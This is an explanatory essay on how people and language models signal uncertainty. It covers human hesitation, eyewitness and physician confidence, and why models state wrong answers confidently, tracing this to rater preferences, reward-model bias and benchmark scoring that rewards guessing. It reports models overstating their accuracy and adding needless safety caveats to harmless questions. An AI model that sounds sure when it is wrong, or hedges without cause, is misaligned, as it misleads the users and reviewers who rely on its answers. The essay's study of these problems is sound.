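*How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2005) gives detailed figures from a repeat of the experiment with 20 adults at Tilburg University. The feeling of knowing is scored from 0 to 1.

| Response | Number | Average feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 575 | 0.94 |
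| Wrong answer | 129 | 0.70 |
| No answer | 96 | 0.43 |

Answers given after a delay had an average feeling of knowing of 0.75, compared with 0.93 for immediate ones. The average was 0.81 for answers with a filler and 0.93 for those without, and 0.84 for answers with a rising tone and 0.91 for those without.

These adults felt less sure when they were wrong, and hesitated more when they felt less sure, but they were still fairly sure of their wrong answers. The rating is an imperfect measure of doubt, because someone can guess wrongly and still expect to recognise the right answer. These averages compare the signs with the speakers' ratings, so they don't give w and r.

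Krahmer and Swerts also tested 21 children aged seven and eight, with easier questions. The children averaged 0.96 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, a wider gap than the adults'. But they showed their doubt less consistently, and their use of fillers was not significantly linked to it. Other adults then watched recordings and judged how certain each speaker was. They gave sure adults 0.79 and unsure adults 0.32, compared with 0.70 and 0.44 for children. Speakers can therefore have strong doubts that observers only partly detect. The observers had an easy task, because the researchers had picked answers from the top and bottom of each speaker's ratings.

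In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), Brennan and Williams played recorded answers to listeners and asked them to judge how much the speakers knew. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that had a rising tone or came after a longer delay. When the researchers edited recordings so that the delay lasted either one second or five, the longer delay lowered the ratings, and a pause filled with "um" or "uh" lowered them more than a silent one. Listeners were therefore reacting to the delay itself, and would presumably do the same if the speaker had paused for a reason other than doubt.

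### Do hesitations predict mistakes?

Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025) compared hesitation with accuracy in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*. They asked 50 Turkish speakers 40 multiple-choice questions, such as how many eyes a bee has, and had them think aloud before answering. The researchers counted fillers, repetitions, corrections and silences longer than a fifth of a second.

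At least one hesitation occurred in 95.8% of the responses, so a reviewer who treated any hesitation as a warning would have had to check nearly all of them. People who hesitated one standard deviation more than average, counted per 100 words, rated their confidence only 0.08 points lower on a four-point scale. The hesitation rate had no detectable link to whether the answer was right.

This is a harder test than Smith and Clark's because people who reason aloud pause to plan their sentences as well as to search their memories, so many of the pauses have nothing to do with the answer. A long silence before a one-word reply is probably a better cue to error, but most reviewers deal with explanations. The experiments on choice blindness also found that people hesitated about as much over false explanations as over real ones.

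### Signs that leak out and signs people choose

Speakers show some signs of doubt unintentionally and others on purpose. Smith and Clark thought speakers show doubt on purpose to avoid implying that they are certain and to look less foolish if they turn out to be wrong. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) include fillers among the signals speakers use to comment on their own performance, such as to announce a delay. Brennan and Williams found no support for the idea that "um" and "uh" mean different things, but speakers could still use fillers deliberately even if both mean the same thing.

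Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, looked for signs of confidence and doubt that speakers give unintentionally. They tested 40 people with no audience, so the participants had little reason to display either for a listener. A screen flashed an invented word for 16 milliseconds, then showed that word beside a similar one. The participants said aloud which word had been flashed and rated their confidence. Confident answers were louder and tended to rise and then fall in pitch, while doubtful ones tended to fall and then rise.

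Even among answers they rated with similar confidence, their pitch early in the word was higher when they were right. Software that analysed pitch, loudness and duration could tell right answers from wrong ones with a score of up to 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Authors can deliberately hedge only where they have noticed a doubt, and those who want to impress can leave the hedge out. A leaked sign might expose a mistake that the author hasn't noticed, but the leak in this experiment was small and took software to measure. If a tool flagged 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, a gap of 20 points, checking the flagged answers in the 100-answer example would find on average 1.8 more errors than the same number of random checks.

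### Judging knowledge from words alone

Text has none of these vocal signs, but its content can still show how much the writer knows. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), 100 people took quizzes on subjects such as US presidents and classic rock, and wrote short descriptions of related pictures. Another 160 people read descriptions by two writers and guessed which writer had scored higher on the quiz.

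The readers chose correctly 65% of the time from one description by each writer, and 74% of the time from twelve. The second figure is close to the best anyone could expect, because even someone who knew how both writers had done on half the questions could predict the winner on the other half only 79% of the time.

Readers mainly looked for specific statements, such as a name or a book title. This was sensible, because writers who got over 90% on the quiz made about three times as many specific statements as those who got under 50%. But a specific statement can be false. One writer correctly recognised Stephen King and then credited him with *Jurassic Park*. Bower and colleagues fitted a formula to the readers' choices:

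log-odds of choosing writer A = constant + 0.32 × (A's extra specific statements) − 0.36 × K × (A's extra false statements)

K is the reader's quiz score, from 0 to 1. A false statement is also a specific one, so it counts in both terms. For a reader who scored 50%, a true detail raises the odds of choosing the writer by about 38%, and a false detail still raises them by about 15%. For a reader who scored 90%, the two terms almost cancel, so a false detail has almost no effect.

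The better-informed readers were closer to the truth. In a similar formula for predicting which writer knew more, true details counted in the writer's favour and false ones very slightly against. Readers who knew little could rely on detail only because few of these writers' specific statements (about 14%) were false. Bower and colleagues warn that detail and fluency may mislead readers of AI answers.

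Signs of doubt such as vagueness are more useful for choosing an author than for finding an error. A writer who describes a picture as "a man with glasses" shows little knowledge but says nothing false. A reviewer who checks only the vague passages may find gaps but miss the false statements, which are in the specific passages.

### Eyewitnesses

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether a confident eyewitness is likely to be right. In 1995, Siegfried Sporer and colleagues combined 30 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.29 between witnesses' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone from the lineup. Many researchers concluded that courts should give confidence little weight.

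John Wixted and Gary Wells argued in 2017 that this conclusion was too pessimistic. A court needs to know how often witnesses who say they are certain turn out to be right, and a correlation doesn't answer that. If nearly all the witnesses in an experiment are both confident and right, the correlation can be low even though confidence is a good guide. Wixted and Wells found that highly confident identifications of a suspect were right well over 90% of the time under good conditions. By this they meant that:

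- the lineup has only one suspect, who doesn't stand out
- the police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there
- the officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is
- the officer records the witness's confidence straight away.

Confidence at trial is a much worse guide. Brandon Garrett studied the trials of people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 57% of the 161 cases with a mistaken eyewitness, testimony showed that the witness hadn't been certain at first. An experiment that Wells and Amy Bradfield published in 1998 suggests how witnesses can become more certain. They showed people a video of a gunman and then a set of photos that didn't include him, and everyone picked someone. Those who were then told they had identified the suspect remembered being more certain when they chose than those who were told nothing.

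Critics, including Elizabeth Loftus, reply that police often don't follow the recommended procedures and that some witnesses are confident and wrong from the start. The accuracy of confident witnesses also depends on how often the police have the right suspect. Suppose witnesses confidently identify 40% of guilty suspects and 1% of innocent ones. About 98% of confident identifications are then right if half of all suspects are guilty, but only about 82% are right if one in ten is guilty.

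The two sides disagree less about when doubt is most informative, which is before anyone has reacted to the answer. A reviewer would therefore learn more from an author's first notes than from the final report. For example, a researcher might write "not sure about this figure" beside a number, then drop the comment after a colleague says the number looks fine.

### Doctors on easy and hard cases

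In a 2013 study by Ashley Meyer and colleagues, 118 US physicians diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder, and rated their confidence out of 10.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

Accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases than on the easier ones, but confidence was less than one point out of ten lower. If a rating of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, the physicians were overconfident by about 58 percentage points on the harder cases and about 17 on the easier ones. A senior colleague who heard only the ratings would have had little warning that almost all the diagnoses of the harder cases were wrong. Physicians who felt more confident also asked for fewer additional tests, so their confidence could have kept them from discovering their errors.

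Four written cases are a small sample, and the harder ones were unusually hard. A 2005 study by Charles Friedman and colleagues used 36 cases and found a mild match between confidence and correctness among medical students, residents and experienced internists. Doctors' confidence therefore carries some information, but it may be a poor guide in the cases where a reviewer most needs it.

Weather forecasters judge their own certainty better than doctors do. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in the 1970s that when US forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Forecasters make many similar predictions and learn each result within a day or so, while a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went to another hospital.

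### Why people believe confident speakers

The confidence heuristic works well when speakers know how much they know. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested it in 2004 with two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate, well-calibrated estimates, and the other gave more extreme, overconfident ones. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

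Confident speakers can lose this advantage when listeners learn that they were wrong. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published in 2007, mock jurors found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one until they learned of a mistake in the testimony. The mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken claim, and a witness who had expressed doubt about it could end up seeming more credible.

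The jurors could make this adjustment only because someone showed them the mistake. Judging whether a source is overconfident in general takes more than one result. Suppose a reviewer checks ten claims from each of two authors who say they are 90% sure of everything. One is right 90% of the time, and the other 70%. If the reviewer becomes suspicious after finding three or more errors, they have a 62% chance of catching the overconfident author and a 7% chance of wrongly suspecting the other. Ten checked claims are a useful start, but a reviewer who sees one report from a stranger doesn't have them.

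A confident manner may also be harder to punish than a confident statement. In later experiments, Tenney and colleagues compared people who stated their confidence with people who showed it through their manner. Once participants saw how badly the overconfident people had performed, they turned against those who had stated their confidence, but still preferred those who had only looked and sounded confident to more cautious people. Someone who only sounds sure can later deny having made any claim, which is harder to do after saying "I'm 95% sure."

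### What a reviewer of human work had

Most of the evidence that hesitation predicts error comes from speech. Readers can't see how long an author hesitated over a sentence, and editing removes false starts and contradictions. Hedges can survive editing, but they are deliberate, and authors also use them for reasons other than doubt. A scientist may write "these results suggest" about a solid finding because colleagues expect modesty, and an editor may cut "I think" from a shaky claim because it sounds weak.

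None of these experiments measured w and r for a finished report, so any figures for one are guesses. In the table, the spoken answers use the rates from the two-step calculation at the start of this section, and the edited report has a gap of only 5 points. As before, 10 of the 100 answers are wrong.

| Source | Wrong answers with a cue | Right answers with a cue | Answers to check | Errors found | Errors found by as many random checks |
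|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 10% | 15 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Spoken answers | 40% | 24% | 25.6 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Edited report | 20% | 15% | 15.5 | 2 | 1.6 |

If these guesses are right, a reviewer who followed the cues in an edited report would miss eight of the ten errors and, on average, find less than half an error more than a reviewer who picked answers at random. A reviewer who could question the author in person would do somewhat better, and one who had checked the author's work for years would also know which subjects to worry about.

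People also gave reviewers a much stronger cue by leaving questions unanswered. In Krahmer and Swerts's experiment, adults answered about 72 of every 100 questions correctly and 16 wrongly. They gave no answer to the other 12, even though the researchers had encouraged them to guess and offered a book token for the most correct answers. If they would have guessed wrongly on all 12, their non-answers marked 43% of the questions they couldn't answer correctly and none of those they could. This 43-point gap is close to the 50-point gap in the original example. Reviewers get the same kind of help from a colleague's draft with "date to come" in the margin, but lose it when an AI draft has every date filled in.

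## Why a model's tone does not track its accuracy

Hedges and gaps help a reviewer only if they appear more often where the author is wrong. Language models in 2024 seemed to produce few of either. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that models seldom hedged even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted models to express their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

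### How often models hedge now

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted the hedges that models add unprompted. They asked five open models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters marked the answers and noted which contained a hedge.

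The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong. If a model with these rates got 10 of 100 answers wrong, it would hedge about 12 answers, and a reviewer who checked those would find 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1.2 from checking as many at random. The 13.6-percentage-point gap between the two rates is far smaller than the 50 points in the original example but close to the 16 points in the made-up figures for spoken human answers. The AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

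Most of the wrong answers were plain statements, like most of the right answers, and only 2.1% of the wrong ones used words such as "definitely". Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged 17.5%.

With the key detail removed, 34% of responses were refusals or requests for the missing information. Among the answers, the error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers that were hedged rose only from 22% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers included a stated assumption about whom or what the question referred to, or a note that something was missing.

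Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They also tested no closed commercial models and asked only for short answers. A model has more room to hedge in a long report, including in the wrong places.

### How often models decline to answer

Leaving a question unanswered was the best cue in the human experiments. The adults at Tilburg University gave no answer to 43% of the questions they didn't get right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, mostly about obscure facts.

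| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 75% of the questions it didn't get right, well above the human figure, while o4-mini gave no answer to 3%. These rates depend on the set-up. In an earlier comparison, Kalai and colleagues reported that GPT-5 Thinking mini left 52% of all questions unanswered and o4-mini left 1%.

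GPT-5-mini also tended to skip questions it would have got wrong. When the researchers told it that wrong answers carried no penalty, it answered almost everything, giving about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only 6 more right ones. This suggests it would have been wrong on about nine in ten of the questions it first left blank. But 57% of the answers it had first chosen to give were wrong too, so a reader still couldn't rely on an answer just because the model had given one.

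Newer models vary as widely. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't fully right, including partial answers and refusals. In late 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Claude Fable 5.1 got the most answers right, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong and only about 10% were partial or missing. Wrong answers therefore made up roughly 70% of those it didn't get fully right, which is its hallucination rate. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, with 37% partial or missing. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but a reviewer would have found it much easier to see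 which questions Carbon couldn't answer.

AI therefore does leave some error cues. Hedges are a weak cue in the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, and gaps are a strong cue in some models but nearly absent in others. Developers' choices seem to matter a great deal, and several aspects of training may explain the assured tone that remains.

### Training text mostly states things

Most books, articles and reference pages state facts. An author who can't find a date usually leaves the sentence out, so a model's training text contains many sentences that give the date of a treaty and few that say "I don't know when they signed it."

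A model's errors are worded the same way as its correct statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that has completed only the first stage of training will invent facts at a rate at least about equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They say this holds even if the text contains no errors and includes many examples of people admitting ignorance.

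Good calibration at this stage doesn't change the tone. As in the earlier treaty example, a model still states a date flatly when it assigns that date a probability of 25%, and if the model is perfectly calibrated, such statements will be wrong three times out of four.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) measured hedging in models that hadn't been trained on human ratings. The researchers generated 30 answers to each question and counted phrases such as "perhaps" and "not sure". A model trained on classical Chinese used them in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar questions lead to more errors, this hedging would direct a reviewer away from the errors. GPT-2 XL, an English model from 2019, assigned clearly lower probabilities to invented history than to real history, but didn't hedge more on unfamiliar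 questions.

These models were small by today's standards, and GPT-2 XL answered only 30 questions. But the results suggest that a model can learn where hedges usually appear in its training text without learning to hedge its own doubtful answers.

### Raters prefer assured answers

Post-training could correct this, since developers can reward a model for hedging in the right places. In one common method, people compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. But if raters like an assured tone, the language model will learn to use one.

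In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write more and less assertive answers, then compared the errors that paid raters found with those found by more careful checking. The raters missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. A wrong answer can therefore win a comparison because its assertive tone led raters to overlook the mistake.

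Some people also choose a false answer when they know it is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT responses about events too recent for it to know about. One response admitted not knowing and the other gave false information, and participants were told this. They preferred the false response in 69.6% of 355 choices. A second group of 80, who then had to judge whether a sentence from the response was true, preferred the false response 68.25% of the time. Yet participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance.

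Participants had no stake in their choices, since they didn't need the answers for anything, and they may have found a paragraph of news more interesting than an apology. The data also have problems. A breakdown by gender reverses the first group's totals, probably because of a labelling error. In the second group, nearly all the choices of the false response came from people with bachelor's degrees, while the few people with more education or less mostly chose the admission. The study gives reason to suspect that raters reward invented answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

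Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also tested whether people want errors marked. Participants chose between an ordinary response and one with the true facts in bold and the false ones crossed out. They chose the ordinary response 60% of the time, and some said it looked neater. In another group, who had to judge a sentence afterwards, the figure was 51%, so people seem to value error cues more when they expect to need them.

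### How training enlarges a small preference

Reward models learn to favour confident answers. In 2024, Jixuan Leng and colleagues attached high or low confidence scores to answers and found that reward models tended to favour the answers with high scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise the result as a bias towards confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

Training can then turn a mild preference into a uniform tone. Suppose raters choose the assured version of two otherwise identical answers 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A standard form of this training has a setting, β, that limits how far the model can move from where it started. If the training runs to its optimum, then

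new odds of an assured answer = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a typical value, the odds of an assured answer grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that hedged 50% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones before training would then hedge 1.7% and 0.4%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 1.3, even though the raters only slightly preferred an assured tone, and no more so on wrong answers than on right ones. Real models keep more of their hedges, because training usually stops well short of the optimum and developers also reward other qualities.

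Post-training changes the token probabilities as well as the wording. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's probabilities for the answer letters A to D with how often each answer was right. The *expected calibration error* rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Later open models follow the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training. The average error rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the researchers used the chat format that ordinary users get. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.06 to 0.11, and Gemma 3 27B from 0.10 to 0.25. The models also became more accurate, by an average of 3.7 percentage points without the chat format and about one more point with it, so developers had a reason to accept the larger error.

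Worse calibration doesn't necessarily make a model's probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who can see those probabilities might therefore still know which answers to check first, but a reader who sees only the prose can't use them.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues add another cause, test scoring, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right, even one in a thousand, therefore earns more on average than "I don't know", which always earns 0.

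A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for a guess is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, the tester therefore sets

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. The figure is 2 in the 2025 preprint but 3 in the *Nature* version. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, by answering. At 70%, it loses an average of 0.2 points, and at 75% its average gain is zero. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9 points.

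The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. These are the scores per 100 questions that GPT-5-mini and o4-mini would get for their SimpleQA answers in the earlier table.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

By the usual measure, o4-mini is the better model. With any penalty above about 0.08, GPT-5-mini is.

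Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Human graders can also unintentionally penalize a model for not answering. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, both raters at first marked many requests for missing information as wrong answers, and the researchers had to correct 247 labels.

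Grading only on accuracy also discourages changes that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When each wrong answer lost one point, the same change raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

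The researchers told the four models how they would score the answers, and the models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But they still overestimated their chances of being right. At penalties of 3 and 9, without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The grading argument explains why models don't admit ignorance better than it explains why they don't hedge. On most of these tests, "I think it was 1658" earns the same point as "It was 1658" if the year is right, and the same zero if it is wrong, so hedging doesn't affect the score, whether or not the hedge is warranted. The preferences of raters and reward models are a more likely reason the guesses sound confident.

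### Models and people on the same questions

People are overconfident too, so a fair comparison requires people and models to answer the same questions. For *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They gave the questions to five models from 2024 or earlier, and asked each human participant ten of them.

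People got 66% of their answers right and thought they had got 70% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people, and o1 was slightly more accurate, but all five models overestimated their accuracy, by 20 percentage points for o1 and up to 60 for GPT-3.5. People also used more of the confidence scale than the models did, rating nearly 35% of their answers as no better than a coin toss, and they got 54% of those right.

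People who said they were 100% sure were right only 81% of the time, and the three best models were about as accurate when they reported 100% confidence. A 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 5 points for people and about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1. At that rate, a model that is right 80% of the time when it reports 100% confidence would be right only about 55% of the time when it reports 90%.

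Sun and colleagues treat this steep drop as a sign that the models have little sense of the limits of their knowledge. The drop makes the percentages misleading to anyone who takes them literally, but it also helps readers find errors, because answers with slightly lower stated confidence are much more likely to be wrong.

In studies published in 2025, Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to predict American football games and Oscar winners, answer trivia questions and identify sketches. Both groups were overconfident, but the chatbots' confidence was slightly more accurate overall. People were better at adjusting their confidence after doing poorly. Gemini correctly identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, then estimated that it had got about 14 right.

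More recent models can be very well calibrated on some tasks. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables gave the true chance. The five models that write out their reasoning averaged 53.5% confidence, and the true chance averaged 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models guessed nearly as well, with an average true chance of 52.8%, but their confidence averaged 66.5%.

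Across all six question sets, the eleven models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school entrance exams and underconfident on science trivia and reading questions. People show the same *hard-easy effect*, in which confidence falls too little as questions get harder. The physicians who diagnosed four written cases are an extreme example. Michael and colleagues had no human participants, so their results can't show that a reasoning model would beat a person at guessing lifespans, but with an average error of less than one point, people could do only slightly better.

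The evidence so far favours people on unfamiliar reasoning problems and in adjusting to failure. It slightly favours models on trivia and forecasts, and the reasoning models may have extended that lead. But nearly all of this evidence concerns confidence percentages that researchers asked for. An ordinary answer contains no percentage, so even a model that could have reported 55% confidence may state the answer without qualification.

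### When models hedge too much

Many users complain of the opposite, that chatbots hedge everything, and they have a point. Sadi and colleagues also asked harmless safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and found a safety caveat in 90.8% of the answers when users said nothing about who they were. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly said that looking towards sunlight can bring on a sneeze, but added "I think" and said it was "not completely confident". The several answers the researchers sampled all agreed, so in this case the wording suggested more doubt than the samples did.

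Medical disclaimers have become rare in AI answers. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou reported in 2025 that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 included a notice such as "I am not a doctor", compared with under 1% in 2025. For models that interpret medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025. The notices reminded patients to see a doctor, but they could help reviewers spot errors only if they were more common on wrong answers, which the counts alone can't show.

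How much a model hedges can also depend on things other than its accuracy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more serious or a user sounds anxious. A worried patient might then get a more definite answer than a calm one, even though the model has no more information about the illness.

Adding hedges to right and wrong answers equally wouldn't help, because only the gap between the two hedging rates matters. If the models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged an extra 20% of each, a reviewer of 100 answers with 10 errors would have 32 hedged answers to check instead of 12. Checking them would still find only 1.2 more errors than checking the same number of answers at random.

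The extra hedges may also lead readers to throw away right answers. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on answers that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time and on those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time.

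## Whether ease of reading makes people accept wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues' participants were responding to words such as "certain" and "maybe". Many AI answers contain no such words but are easy to read, and that alone may make them more persuasive. Psychologists began testing this idea, the fluency heuristic, long before chatbots existed.

### Colour, rhyme and repetition

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several things that affect how easily people take in a statement: the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. None of these affects whether the statement is true, so researchers can vary them and see whether people's judgments change.

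*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, which stand out on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the statements that were easier to read true more often than chance would predict, and the others about as often as chance.

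Rhyme is closer to the smoothness of AI prose because both come from the wording. In 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that people thought sayings were truer when they rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when they didn't ("Birds of a feather flock conjointly").

Repetition has a larger effect. In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of 40 statements from 1 to 7, including the false claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. In a later session, participants heard and rated 20 of those statements again, along with 20 new ones. They rated the repeated statements higher.

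Psychologists compare the size of such effects with a measure called *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In Reber and Schwarz's experiment, *d* was about 0.13 for colour. In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues published an analysis of many experiments on repetition, in which *d* was 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.49 means that a randomly chosen score for a repeated statement would be higher than one for a new statement 64% of the time. The equivalent figure for colour is 54%, and 50% would mean no effect.

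The colour result is probably the better guide to AI answers, since people usually read an answer only once. People may also believe a repeated statement because they remember hearing it before and treat that as confirmation. However, Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, point out that repetition raises belief even in statements people don't recognise. In one experiment they describe, participants learned that every statement in a man's voice was true and every statement in a woman's voice was false, or the reverse. Participants were later more likely to believe the statements labelled false than statements they had never heard. This effect could make readers more likely to believe a wrong figure that a long AI report repeats in its introduction, a table and the summary.

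Knowing the right answer doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed students false statements such as "A sari is the name of the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots". Students rated such statements as more true when they had seen them before, even if a separate test showed that they knew the right answer, in this case a kilt. This suggests that people don't always consult what they know, though the higher ratings don't mean that the students came to believe the statements.

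Nadia Brashier and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who judged whether statements were true when they first read them were later less affected by repetition, as long as they knew enough to judge. A reviewer who checks claims from the start may therefore be better protected than one who first reads a draft for interest, though only on familiar subjects.

### The failed font experiments

One well-known line of fluency research has not held up. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the puzzles in an ordinary font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a font that was hard to read. The researchers concluded that difficult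 reading makes people think more carefully. If they were right, smooth AI prose would make readers less careful, and a reviewer could catch more errors by switching to a less readable font.

Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of more than 7,000 participants. They reported in 2015 that the font had no effect on how many puzzles people solved. Other researchers had suggested that hard-to-read text helps students remember more, but Heping Xie and colleagues analyzed 25 papers in 2018 and found practically no effect on memory.

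In a 2008 paper, Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz tested the same idea on a task closer to reviewing, spotting the mistake in the trick question about Moses and the Ark. When the font was easy to read, 88% of people missed the mistake, compared with 53% when it was hard to read. The experiment was small, and the failures with other tasks are a good reason to wait for a large replication before relying on the result.

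These failures count against the claim that difficult text makes people careful. The separate claim that easy text seems truer has better support, because many laboratories have replicated the repetition effect. There is less evidence on colour, and the font experiments show that a striking result from a few dozen students may not replicate.

### Ease as a learned sign of truth

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people treat ease as a sign of truth because it usually is one. There are countless wrong figures for the height of the Great Pyramid but only one right figure, so a number that a reader keeps coming across is probably right. They calculate the chance that an easy statement is true with Bayes' theorem:

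P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

They apply this only to statements a person has met before, and assume that the true and false ones are equally easy. The formula then reduces to P(true). If 90% of the statements someone has met are true, an easy one has a 90% chance of being true. In one experiment, people judged about 60% of repeated statements true. At that rate they would be right 58% of the time:

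0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

This is better than chance, which is the standard Reber and Unkelbach set. But a reader who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time, and neither reader could tell which statements were false. Under this assumption, difficulty is equally common in true and false statements, so it can't be an error cue.

In practice, false statements may well be harder to take in than true ones, because they fit less well with what a reader already knows. Suppose that half the claims in a poor draft are true, and that 60% of the true claims feel easy to read but only 30% of the false ones do. A claim that feels easy then has a 67% chance of being true. If an AI tool rewrites the draft so that 90% of both feel easy, that chance falls to 50%, and a reader who still relies on ease will be using a cue that no longer helps separate true claims from false ones.

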